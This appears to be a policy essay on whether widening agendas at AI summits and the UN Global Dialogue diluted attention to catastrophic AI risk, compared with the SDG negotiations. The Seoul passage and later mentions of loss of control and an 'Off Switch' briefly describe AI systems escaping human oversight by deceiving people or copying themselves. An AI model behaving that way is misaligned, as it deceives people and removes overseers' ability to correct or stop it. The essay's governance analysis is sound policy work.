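| Summit | Themes | Words on catastrophic risk | Commitments with a date or an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Identifying the safety risks of the most capable AI; policies to manage them | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Governments would meet again in 2024 |
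| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | "Severe" risks, with examples | Companies would publish safety frameworks, and governments would work on risk thresholds, before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access, trustworthy AI, innovation, work, sustainability, international cooperation | None | None on catastrophic risk |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI resources, growth and social good, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills, efficient and resilient systems | None | Companies would share data on how people use AI and improve testing across languages |

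Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration together with the EU. The declaration mentioned bias, privacy and the SDGs as well as catastrophic risks, but both items on its agenda for future work were about safety. The governments also backed a scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The agenda had already widened by the Seoul summit, where leaders made innovation and inclusivity goals equal to safety. But the wording on the gravest risks became more specific. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU described AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and systems that might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves, in a statement that China did not sign. Sixteen companies promised to set risk limits and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep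 within those limits.

The larger change came in Paris, where about 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement that listed safety as one of several qualities AI should have, along with openness and transparency. They praised the first two summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not mention catastrophic harm or the thresholds they had promised to work on. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little on national security.

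Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, this time including the United States. Governments treated security and trust mainly as conditions for spreading the benefits of AI, and stressed voluntary, industry-led measures. The companies' two promises may be useful, but unlike the Seoul promises, neither limits dangerous capabilities.

Safety was still discussed at the meeting itself. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a session in New Delhi where the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that harms from AI cross borders and need a coordinated response. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, described work on a common way to report AI incidents, and participants discussed an international centre for responding to them. Delegates interested in catastrophic risk could therefore discuss it with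 others there, but the governments did not make anyone responsible for following up in their joint text.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The series has no fixed remit, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco and Trager, 2025) treats the summits' scope as a design choice that is still open.

### The UN's seven themes

The UN's AI agenda was wide from the start. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments promised a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. The General Assembly established the Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Under the Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the discussions should help AI contribute to the SDGs and help close digital divides.

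Governments left out military AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that this makes it unclear how the UN will treat technology with both civilian and military uses. Some catastrophic risks involve such technology. For example, a model that helps design medicines might also help design a pathogen.

The resolution that created the Dialogue has seven themes, lettered (a) to (g). The organisers grouped them into four clusters for the first session, as the United Nations lists them:

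| Cluster | Themes in the resolution |
|---|---|
| 1. Opportunities and implications | (c) Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| 2. Bridging AI divides | (b) Capacity-building; (g) open-source software, open data and open models |
| 3. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | (a) Safe, secure and trustworthy systems; (d) interoperability of governance approaches |
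| 4. Human rights | (e) Protection of human rights; (f) transparency, accountability and human oversight |

Safety came first in the resolution but third in the programme, where it shared a cluster with interoperability, which here means making different countries' rules and tests work together. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, interpret this order as a sign that the UN sees greater access to AI as good in itself and lack of access as the main problem. That may read too much into the order, since every cluster had its own discussion. Pairing safety with interoperability probably mattered more, because participants in a safety session could spend their time on whether one country's certificates are valid in another.

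The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The session opened with the preliminary report of the scientific panel, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

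The panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, describes a related warning that the evidence governments need for sound policy might come too late to act on. The panel also covered human rights, environmental damage and the concentration of power in a few companies, so its report is as broad as the Dialogue's agenda. But Bengio's separate report on AI safety, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, has continued alongside it, with a new edition in 2026.

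The Geneva meeting addressed severe risks from AI. Announcing the meeting for UN News, Kawamori (2026) asked in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* whether AI could benefit everyone without "catastrophic harm". According to a participant's notes in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, several leaders, including the president of Ireland, warned about companies moving towards AI that improves itself and leaves people with less control. They argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds.

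*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by international lawyers for EJIL:Talk!, found very little in governments' statements about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. The recurring theme was access to the technology. *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), an essay in PassBlue, a news site about the UN, similarly argues that the UN looks only at the "demand side" of AI, meaning the people and countries that use it, and neglects oversight of the systems themselves.

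### What the submissions asked for

The consultation before the Geneva session is the best evidence of what different groups wanted from the UN. It began in January 2026 and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, human oversight, and the social and economic implications of AI also ranked high.

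On the consultation form, respondents could choose up to four of the seven themes as priorities for urgent action, as the OECD's submission (2026) shows. They were not asked to rank them, so the theme that came first was presumably the one chosen most often. Someone who picked four themes at random would have had a 4/7 chance, or about 57 percent, of including safety.

A count like this shows how many people support a theme, but not how strongly. Safety would come first if 80 out of 100 respondents chose it and 60 chose capacity-building, even if only 10 considered safety the most important theme and 50 considered capacity-building the most important. The result for governments has the same weakness, so their first choice doesn't show that they cared little about safety, which may have been a close second.

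Any overall total depends on who responded. Aneja and Gupta report that civil society sent the largest share of the submissions and that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. If all 193 UN members had sent one submission each, they would have made up at most about 13 percent of the total. Comparing the groups with each other avoids this problem. Companies, researchers and campaigners mostly agreed on safety, which is striking because they agree on so little else.

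The organisations that chose safety did not all mean the same thing by it. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) included large-scale harm from accidents, malicious use or loss of control in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) supported its choice of safety by citing the latest edition of Bengio's report, which found rapidly growing evidence of harm from AI. But a joint submission from CCG, an Indian research centre, and GNI, a human rights network (2026), asked the UN to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy.

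CCIA (2026), from an industry association, chose safety, capacity-building, implications and interoperability, but not human rights or transparency. It then proposed merging the seven themes into three groups and broadening "AI Safety" to include both human rights and transparency. This would have shortened the agenda without removing anything from it, much as the SDSN kept its list to ten goals by using broad headings.

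The consultation form did not list catastrophic risk as an option. Respondents could choose "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" whether they feared a loss of human control or thought the UN already heard too much about such fears. The consultation is therefore good evidence that people outside government want action on safety in some sense, but weak evidence that they want the UN to concentrate on catastrophe.

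### What the co-chairs recorded

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who co-chaired the Dialogue, published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". The table shows these alongside the consultation results.

| Theme | Result in the consultation | Place in the four areas |
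|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | First among governments | The whole of the second area |
| Safety | First among most other groups | No area of its own; the first refers to weighing opportunities against risks |
| Transparency and human oversight | Ranked high | Not mentioned |
| Social and economic implications | Ranked high | Part of the first area |
| Human rights | Not among the themes the UN singled out | The third area, with particular attention to children |
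| Interoperability | Not among the themes the UN singled out | Part of the fourth area, on cooperation |

The governments' first choice did much better than everyone else's. However, the four areas are only a small part of the summary, and the co-chairs were recording where participants agreed. A subject can be missing even if it matters greatly to many participants, because they disagree about what to do.

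Disagreement doesn't fully explain why the co-chairs gave safety no area of its own, because human rights made the list. EJIL:Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statements from Japan, Türkiye, or the G77 and China, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI policy to rest on international human rights law. Those who left human rights out may not have opposed them, but the co-chairs evidently had some freedom to decide what counted as convergence.

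None of the seven themes was about children, yet their protection stood out among the recurring subjects, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). A subject can evidently become prominent without its own heading if enough governments raise it.

The next stage is more selective. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas". The outcome of these talks will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back to back with a UN forum on science and technology for the SDGs. Governments would not be setting priorities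 among the seven themes if they only restated them all as priority areas.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's earlier advice, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), was more ambitious. It suggested that the Dialogue aim for a Global AI Governance Roadmap to move from fragmented efforts to action. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica's delegate proposed a smaller plan during the Geneva session, under which countries would agree before the 2027 session on shared terms, comparable ways to classify risks, and incident reports that can pass from one system to another. Nobody has yet taken charge of this plan, but Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports it because the steps are technical and governments could take them even while relations between the great powers are poor.

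### Narrower channels

Other efforts cover fewer subjects or fewer countries. The most important politically is between the United States and China. After a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In its own statement, China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

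This is close to the narrow agenda that people worried about catastrophe want, and it includes the governments of the two countries with the strongest AI industries. The title of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* gives a reason to expect such talks to work. But two governments can close a channel as quickly as they opened it. Only two months earlier, Brookings' briefing paper *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two countries as moving apart on AI. The different names for the dialogue also suggest that they have not settled what it is about.

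National and regional laws are more definite. GCSP describes how the EU's AI Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, while California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of a model and loss of control over one. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab tests for extreme risks before it releases a model. None of these measures depends on the UN's agenda, and SB 53 would remain in force even if international summits did not address catastrophic risks.

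Technical standards are a third route. Stokel-Walker reports that the ITU adopted a standard in March 2025 for comparing the large models behind many AI products, and that a Chinese state-backed academy is leading an effort to turn it into a testing system. The people who write such tests influence what counts as safe. But a test can measure translation or arithmetic precisely and still not detect whether a model can help with a biological weapon.

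### Testing for dilution

Catastrophic risk is less prominent in the official texts than it was in 2023. Whether the added themes caused this depends on whether one considers attention, resources, accountability or wording.

Attention is easiest to misjudge because safety's share fell while the meetings grew. A very rough measure is the delegation-day, meaning one delegation attending for one day. The 28 countries at Bletchley Park spent 28 × 2 = 56 delegation-days there, nearly all on safety. The 163 delegations in Geneva spent 326. Dividing those equally among the four clusters would give the safety cluster about 82, more than at Bletchley Park, while dividing them equally among the seven themes would give safety alone about 47, slightly fewer.

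Catastrophic risk was only part of the theme. If it took up a fifth of the safety cluster, it received about 16 delegation-days, far fewer than before. The real division of time was certainly less even. The calculation mainly shows that safety as a whole could have kept most of its attention while catastrophic risk lost much of what it had.

There is little evidence that the wider agendas took resources from work on catastrophic risk. None of the four main summit texts set aside money for that work, so later hosts had no such fund to divide. National governments fund their own institutes to test models for dangerous capabilities. At the Paris summit, governments and foundations started Current AI, a body for public-interest uses of AI, with about $400 million. This took money from safety work only if the donors would otherwise have spent some of it there.

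The case for a loss of accountability is stronger. At the Seoul summit, companies and governments both took on work to finish before the Paris summit. About a dozen companies had published safety frameworks by the Paris summit or soon after, but governments at Paris only took note of the voluntary commitments. They set up no review of which companies had complied and did not report on their own work on thresholds. These omissions would probably have been more awkward at a summit devoted to safety.

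The UN's scientific panel must now present its findings at every Dialogue, so a government could face questions every year about the gap between capabilities and safeguards. But Aneja and Gupta point out that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments or to hold powerful companies to account. It also rarely identified who was responsible for the harms under discussion.

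The wording clearly weakened between Seoul and Paris. But the Paris text was not a revision of the Seoul text, so there is no record of governments deleting a threshold to make room for work or the environment. In the SDG talks, by contrast, the 2°C limit on warming appeared in one draft and was missing from the next day's. Seoul also complicates a simple account of dilution, because governments there added two themes and became more precise about severe risks in the same week.

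### Why catastrophic risk lost ground

Much of the change came from the host governments, whose priorities shaped each summit's text. Britain called its meeting a safety summit and built the agenda around safety. France wanted investment and a larger role for Europe, and India wanted poorer countries to have a share in the technology. There is little reason to think France would have chosen catastrophic risk if it had held a summit on a single theme. Catastrophic risk lost its place because the hosts had other priorities, and a shorter agenda would not have restored it.

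The growth in the number of countries had a similar effect. Suppose that 20 of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park put safety first, and that 27 of another 135 did so, for a total of the 163 countries that went to Geneva. The 20 and the 27 are invented for illustration. Safety would then have been the first choice of 71 percent of the smaller group and 29 percent of the larger one, even though no government had changed its mind and the number putting safety first had risen from 20 to 47. Someone who reads only the joint texts could mistake this for a loss of interest in safety.

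American policy was important at the Paris summit. President Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. But the agenda had begun to widen at Seoul under the previous administration, and France had chosen the main themes for Paris before the American election. The United States then refused to sign a text that hardly mentioned severe risks, so it can't have been objecting to strong language about them.

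Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as absent from the Geneva Dialogue or peripheral to it, although the G20 Interfaith Forum records an American statement there. The American speaker stressed widespread AI adoption and called for industry to be a full partner. Yet within three months the same administration had agreed to talks with China. The administration seems to object less to the subject than to dealing with it through the UN, so American policy is a poor explanation for any general neglect of catastrophic risk.

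Commercial competition is harder to separate from the other causes, because it influences both the hosts and the United States. France used its summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI, and a government seeking investors has a reason to avoid talk of limits. Competition may also explain why the companies' promises changed from limiting risk at Seoul to sharing data in New Delhi. But the companies were already competing fiercely when they made the stronger promises in 2024, so competition alone doesn't explain the change.

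These explanations leave room for some dilution, most plausibly in accountability, where the crowded Paris agenda may have made it easier to skip a review of the promises made in Seoul. Direct evidence would be a case in which a government wanted to discuss thresholds but gave up because other items took up the time. The public texts show no such case, although they might not record one.

The wide agenda has also brought some new support for reducing catastrophic risk. After the Geneva session, five civil society coalitions published the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), a joint report on what they wanted from the UN. It covers data, languages, energy use, workers and much else. The coalitions ask governments to treat gender as a basic part of safety. They also want governments to ban or suspend AI uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, such as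 social scoring, biometric mass surveillance and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

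## Which lessons carry over to AI and which do not

People who argue from this precedent believe that certain features of the UN negotiations made the old priorities lose out when governments wrote the SDGs, and that international talks on AI have the same features. They conclude that a broad AI agenda will reduce the priority given to catastrophic AI risk.

The first premise is too strong. The way governments negotiated the SDGs explains fairly well why the list grew, but the clearest loss that followed was only that the UN could review each subject in depth less often. A more careful argument is that AI agendas will probably grow for the same reasons, and that catastrophic risk may then get less scrutiny. Even this depends on how similar AI negotiations are to the SDG negotiations.

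### Four features compared

| Feature | SDG negotiations | AI summits | UN Dialogue on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Governments adopted one text without a vote | A government can refuse to sign, and the others go ahead | All 193 UN members can take part, and governments must look for common ground |
| Cheap additions | A few delegations could get a target added if nobody objected strongly | The host chooses the themes | Speakers can fit almost any subject under the seven themes |
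| No power to delete | The co-chairs could not cut seventeen goals to fifteen | Each host starts a new text and can leave anything out | The themes are fixed, but the co-chairs choose what to stress |
| Voluntary follow-up | Governments review themselves if they wish | Nobody tracks promises from one summit to the next | The Dialogue has no power to enforce anything |

The lesson that carries over most closely to AI is that commitments matter only if someone keeps following up on them. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* warns that without monitoring, summit commitments may become "performative". DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) finds that the New Delhi declaration contains principles but no accountability mechanisms.

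In 2014, it was easy to add a target if nobody objected to it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that the target on sustainable tourism was missing from the revised draft and was added because several delegations asked for it. A target on access to banking and insurance was added even later. One delegate asked several times for a target on alternative development as a way to combat the drug problem, but a group of delegates opposed it every time and it stayed out. An AI agenda that grows this way will tend to fill up with uncontroversial subjects, such as skills training. Limits on dangerous systems are likely to meet more resistance, especially from governments of countries whose companies build those systems.

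The comparison with the AI summits fails on how easily items can be removed. Items on the SDG list were very hard to remove, which is partly why maternal mortality kept its numerical target and deadline. At the summits, the French hosts could drop catastrophic risk because they did not have to start from earlier hosts' texts. Someone who wants to keep catastrophic risk on the agenda might therefore prefer a text that is as hard to reopen as the SDGs.

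The UN Dialogue resembles the SDG talks more than the AI summits do, because it has the same members and also works towards agreement. Stokel-Walker reports that Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, said in Geneva in July 2026 that finding agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". The warning from the SDGs therefore applies better to the UN's AI agenda than to the summits.

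### Where the two problems differ

Development goals need action from nearly every government, since each runs its own schools and clinics. By contrast, a few companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems. Those countries could agree on limits without the other 180 or so, and they can meet elsewhere if the UN's agenda is too crowded. Dilution at the UN is therefore less harmful than it would be if the UN were the only place to talk.

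A small group of countries must still include the right ones. If a tenth of governments neglect child health, children everywhere else still benefit. But if one leading company ignores a safety limit, it might cause the very disaster that the others avoided. Suppose that five companies can build dangerous systems, and that each has an independent 90 percent chance of respecting a limit. The chance that all five respect it is:

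0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

With ten companies, the chance falls to about 0.35. Bringing 150 governments without such companies into the talks would not raise either figure, but losing one government that has such companies could be disastrous.

The number of companies may not stay small. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that training the leading systems currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. It also expects developers to release highly capable models openly, for anyone to use. If either happened, many more governments would need to cooperate, and the problem would become more like the SDGs.

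The kind of action needed also differs. A list of goals works mainly by guiding budgets and policies. A vaccination programme with four fifths of its budget can still vaccinate many children, but a limit on AI that nobody can check may achieve nothing. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to monitor dangerous AI development and stop it on demand. First place on a list of seven themes would not provide any of these.

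Barnett and Scher's proposal rests partly on their view that building AI far more capable than people in the near future would lead to human extinction by default, a view many researchers reject. They argue that sceptics should still want the ability to stop AI development, since it would also help against terrorism. But Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the ITU, said in Geneva that binding global rules are essentially out of reach in the present political climate. Barnett and Scher's first research questions include how to create a common understanding of the risks and win support from different actors. A broad forum with no binding powers might help with that early work, even if it could never run the switch.

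AI also changes too fast for a fifteen-year list of goals. Agreeing on the SDG indicators alone took almost two years, and a threshold for dangerous AI could be out of date in that time. An AI agreement therefore needs a way to revise technical details without reopening the whole agreement, as when statisticians added an SDG indicator on antimicrobial resistance in 2020.

Frequent meetings make mistakes easier to correct. Governments held four AI summits in 27 months, so a subject that one host leaves out can return within a year or so. A country that failed to get its subject into the SDGs would have to wait until 2030, so countries had a strong reason to fight for a place. Governments probably have less reason to crowd every subject into each AI text. But a new text every year also makes it easier to forget last year's promises.

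### Three options for the summits

In a memo written shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and Trager set out three possible scopes for the summits. They define "advanced AI" as systems at least as capable as the most powerful ones available.

| Scope | What it covers | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI only | The safety of the most capable systems, as at Bletchley Park | Concentrated progress on critical risks | May seem too negative and push opportunities aside |
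| Advanced AI plus its opportunities | Also scientific discovery, public benefits and fair access, as at Seoul | Attracts more participants and keeps a clear focus | Less time for risk alone |
| Advanced AI plus other topics | Also subjects not specific to advanced AI, such as misinformation or the future of work, as at Paris | The most inclusive | Unclear who should attend and which issues need this forum |

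The drawback given for the middle option follows from its wider scope, but Velasco and Trager raise no objection to that option. They worry most about the third, because it would bring in many more technology companies and could draw the summits into disputes such as how to regulate social media. They also say that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, succeeded partly because its scope was clear.

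Velasco and Trager recommend splitting the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, and governments would concentrate their political declarations there. Track 2 would cover the public benefits of advanced AI and include many more countries, and the host would set its agenda. Velasco and Trager argue that no other forum concentrates on the most capable systems, while the UN, the G20 and others already discuss AI more generally. In a July 2026 update, they renewed the proposal so that wider engagement would not take away from work on the most capable systems.

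The memo suggests sixteen possible members for Track 1, including the United States, China, India and the EU. None is from Africa or Latin America, so Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, would move to Track 2 unless the members added them. The leading AI companies would have a place in Track 1, perhaps as observers. Two of the memo's thirty authors worked at one of those companies, Google DeepMind, though the memo notes that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

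The SDG talks suggest where opposition would come from. Developing countries refused to confine promises of money and technology to Goal 17, because the separate Millennium goal on such promises had disappointed them. Countries in Track 2 might object for a similar reason, since the subject many of them care about most would be excluded from the talks where governments make commitments.

### Four ways to protect a priority

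Governments could limit an international AI agenda to a fixed number of items and require each new item to replace an old one. They would need to agree on the number early, before they consult anyone. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network kept its list to ten goals this way. Governments set no number for the SDGs, and by the time the co-chairs proposed fifteen, any merger meant that an identifiable group would lose out.

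A limit on the size of an agenda also has to cover commitments, because a limit on headings alone encourages negotiators to put more commitments under each one. In June 2014 Belarus asked the Open Working Group to reduce the number of goals "without losing their content", and suggested moving parts of the goal on peaceful societies into the one on gender equality, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of the UN General Assembly's (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2014). The High-Level Panel proposed only twelve goals, but the research institute IIED counts 51 targets under them.

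A strict limit would force negotiators to drop some priorities, and catastrophic risk could be one of them. "Safety" would probably survive a cut from seven AI themes to five, but governments could use that heading for fraud and privacy instead. A milder rule, requiring negotiators to record and explain deletions, would make them easier to accept. Kamau promised in 2014 that the Open Working Group's report would list every target removed from the drafts and explain why. Those whose priorities were dropped could use such a record in the next round of negotiations.

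A second choice is to consult widely but let a small group write the text. The UN High-Level Panel on the Post-2015 Development Agenda agreed on a fairly selective list. The Center for Global Development's *The High Level Panel Report* (2013) expressed hope that "maybe (maybe)" the General Assembly could manage something similar, but the Assembly did not. The panel's members could agree more easily because they had called their list "illustrative rather than prescriptive", and nobody had to carry it out.

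The panel also lost some legitimacy. IBON International's *Campaign for People's Goals responds to post-2015 report* (2013) welcomed the panel's move beyond the narrow MDGs but said its report failed to meet civil society's expectations. The UN faced a similar complaint in July 2026, when it launched a commission on AI with heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Critics objected in an open letter that the commission left out civil society and academics.

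Separating public consultation from drafting would probably do little to shorten an agenda, since governments were responsible for most of the added length in 2014. Limiting how many governments draft the agenda might do more, but a small group protects only what its members value, as the Paris summit showed. It may be better to have a small group of scientists define dangerous capabilities and let governments accept or reject the definitions.

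Ranking the items has the least evidence behind it, because governments never ranked the SDGs. Many speakers in the Open Working Group conceded that the goals were powerful because they focused attention on a set of priorities, but they could not agree on what to leave out. A ranking might help officials decide what to do first, but it might also harm the item its supporters want to protect. Climate change came last of sixteen issues in the UN's public survey, so a list based on that survey would have put it at the bottom or left it out.

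Catastrophic AI risk could suffer in the same way because opinions about it are so divided. Suppose that 100 governments rank seven subjects, and that 30 put catastrophic risk first while 70 put it last. Its average rank is:

(30 × 1 + 70 × 7) ÷ 100 = 5.2

If governments voted to rank the subjects on an international AI agenda, catastrophic risk would finish behind a subject that every government placed fourth, unless it already had broad support. Without that support, its advocates may be better off avoiding a vote on its rank.

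The remaining choice, a separate forum with a measurable commitment, has the best support. Separate climate treaty talks produced a stronger temperature limit than the SDGs did, although strong political backing probably explains part of the difference. There is also some evidence from AI, where about a dozen companies published safety frameworks after promising at the Seoul summit to do so by a set date. In February 2026, Chatham House called the New Delhi summit "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" and recommended a similar route, with solutions worked out in smaller settings and later spread through the large gatherings.

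A measure can still fail to capture its goal. Broadband subscriptions, for example, are a poor measure of scientific cooperation. If governments tracked the share of leading AI models that outside experts test before release, a result of nine out of ten would look good even if the untested model was the most dangerous. A separate forum also strains small delegations and loses much of its value if a major government leaves.

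### The case for a broad agenda

Most countries had no part in designing the most capable AI systems, but those systems will affect their people. Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the UN's advisory body on AI, and James Manyika, a Google executive, complained that too many countries were left out of key policy discussions (Artigas and Manyika, 2024). *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that Global Majority countries, which are mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, must be fairly represented and meaningfully involved in developing the rules, because AI affects societies differently.

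Consent has practical value too. A limit on who may train powerful AI systems also limits who may profit from them. Governments that had no say in it may suspect that it is really meant to keep them behind, and they could host companies that want to avoid it. African countries discussed people, infrastructure, data, models, applications, entrepreneurship and governance at their own AI summit. Forty-nine of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the resulting declaration, which came with a proposal for a $60 billion fund. An agenda with nothing on infrastructure or investment would give these governments little reason to take part.

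Present harms also matter in themselves. Someone who loses a welfare payment because of a faulty automated decision has suffered an injustice, whether or not the same technology could one day cause a catastrophe. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, say they take long-term risks seriously but want accountability to come before speculation about human-level AI. Present harms are also observable, so governments can tell whether a policy reduces them much more easily than whether it has prevented a catastrophe that has never happened.

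Many remedies could help with both ordinary and extreme harms from AI, including incident reports, outside testing and clear rules about who is responsible. A regulator that can demand a company's records in a discrimination case may be able to use the same power when a model behaves dangerously. A government that builds these powers now will have trained staff and working procedures if a graver danger appears. Victims of present harms, and the groups that represent them, also supply political support for regulation in years when few people are thinking about catastrophe.

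*GCRs mitigation the missing Sustainable Development Goal*, an exploratory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers pushing for more coverage of global catastrophic risks in the next set of UN goals. It cites COVID-19 as an example of how development depends on preventing disasters. On this view, advocates should work to add catastrophic risk to the broad agenda rather than to keep other subjects out.

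### What supporters of a narrow agenda can reply

A long list of subjects doesn't guarantee that more people have a say. The New Delhi summit had seven themes and recorded 600,000 participants, yet critics complained of corporate capture and said that civil society had been physically excluded (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*). A treaty on a narrow subject can also have wide membership. Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, which dealt with one group of chemicals. The demand for consent is therefore a good reason to invite more governments to talks on catastrophic risk, but a weaker reason to add subjects to those talks.

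When more governments participate, more of them can slow or weaken a decision. Supporters of a broad agenda hope to trade benefits for cooperation, perhaps by offering poorer countries computing power in return for accepting safety rules. The 1992 Rio bargain was a trade of this kind, and it left developing countries disappointed. A similar offer on AI would probably need money set aside in advance to be believable.

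Present harms can receive proper attention without sharing a meeting with catastrophic risk. National courts and regulators deal with discrimination and fraud, and several international bodies already discuss them. Velasco and Trager argue that no other forum concentrates on the most capable systems. If they are right, a wider summit agenda takes time from the subject with the fewest other places to be discussed. This argument depends on how well the other forums work, and it may not reassure someone in a country with weak courts.

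The remedies also overlap only partly. Protecting a powerful model from theft does little for someone who has lost a welfare payment, and a check for bias in hiring will not reveal whether a model can help make a pathogen. Some aims may conflict. One of the UN Dialogue's seven themes includes open models, which people can download and run themselves, giving poorer countries access without a foreign company's permission. But Barnett and Scher warn that the open release of highly capable models would greatly increase the risk of misuse, such as in developing biological weapons, and a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. Governments that put open models and catastrophic risk on the same agenda would have to decide how capable a model can be before it is too dangerous to release openly.
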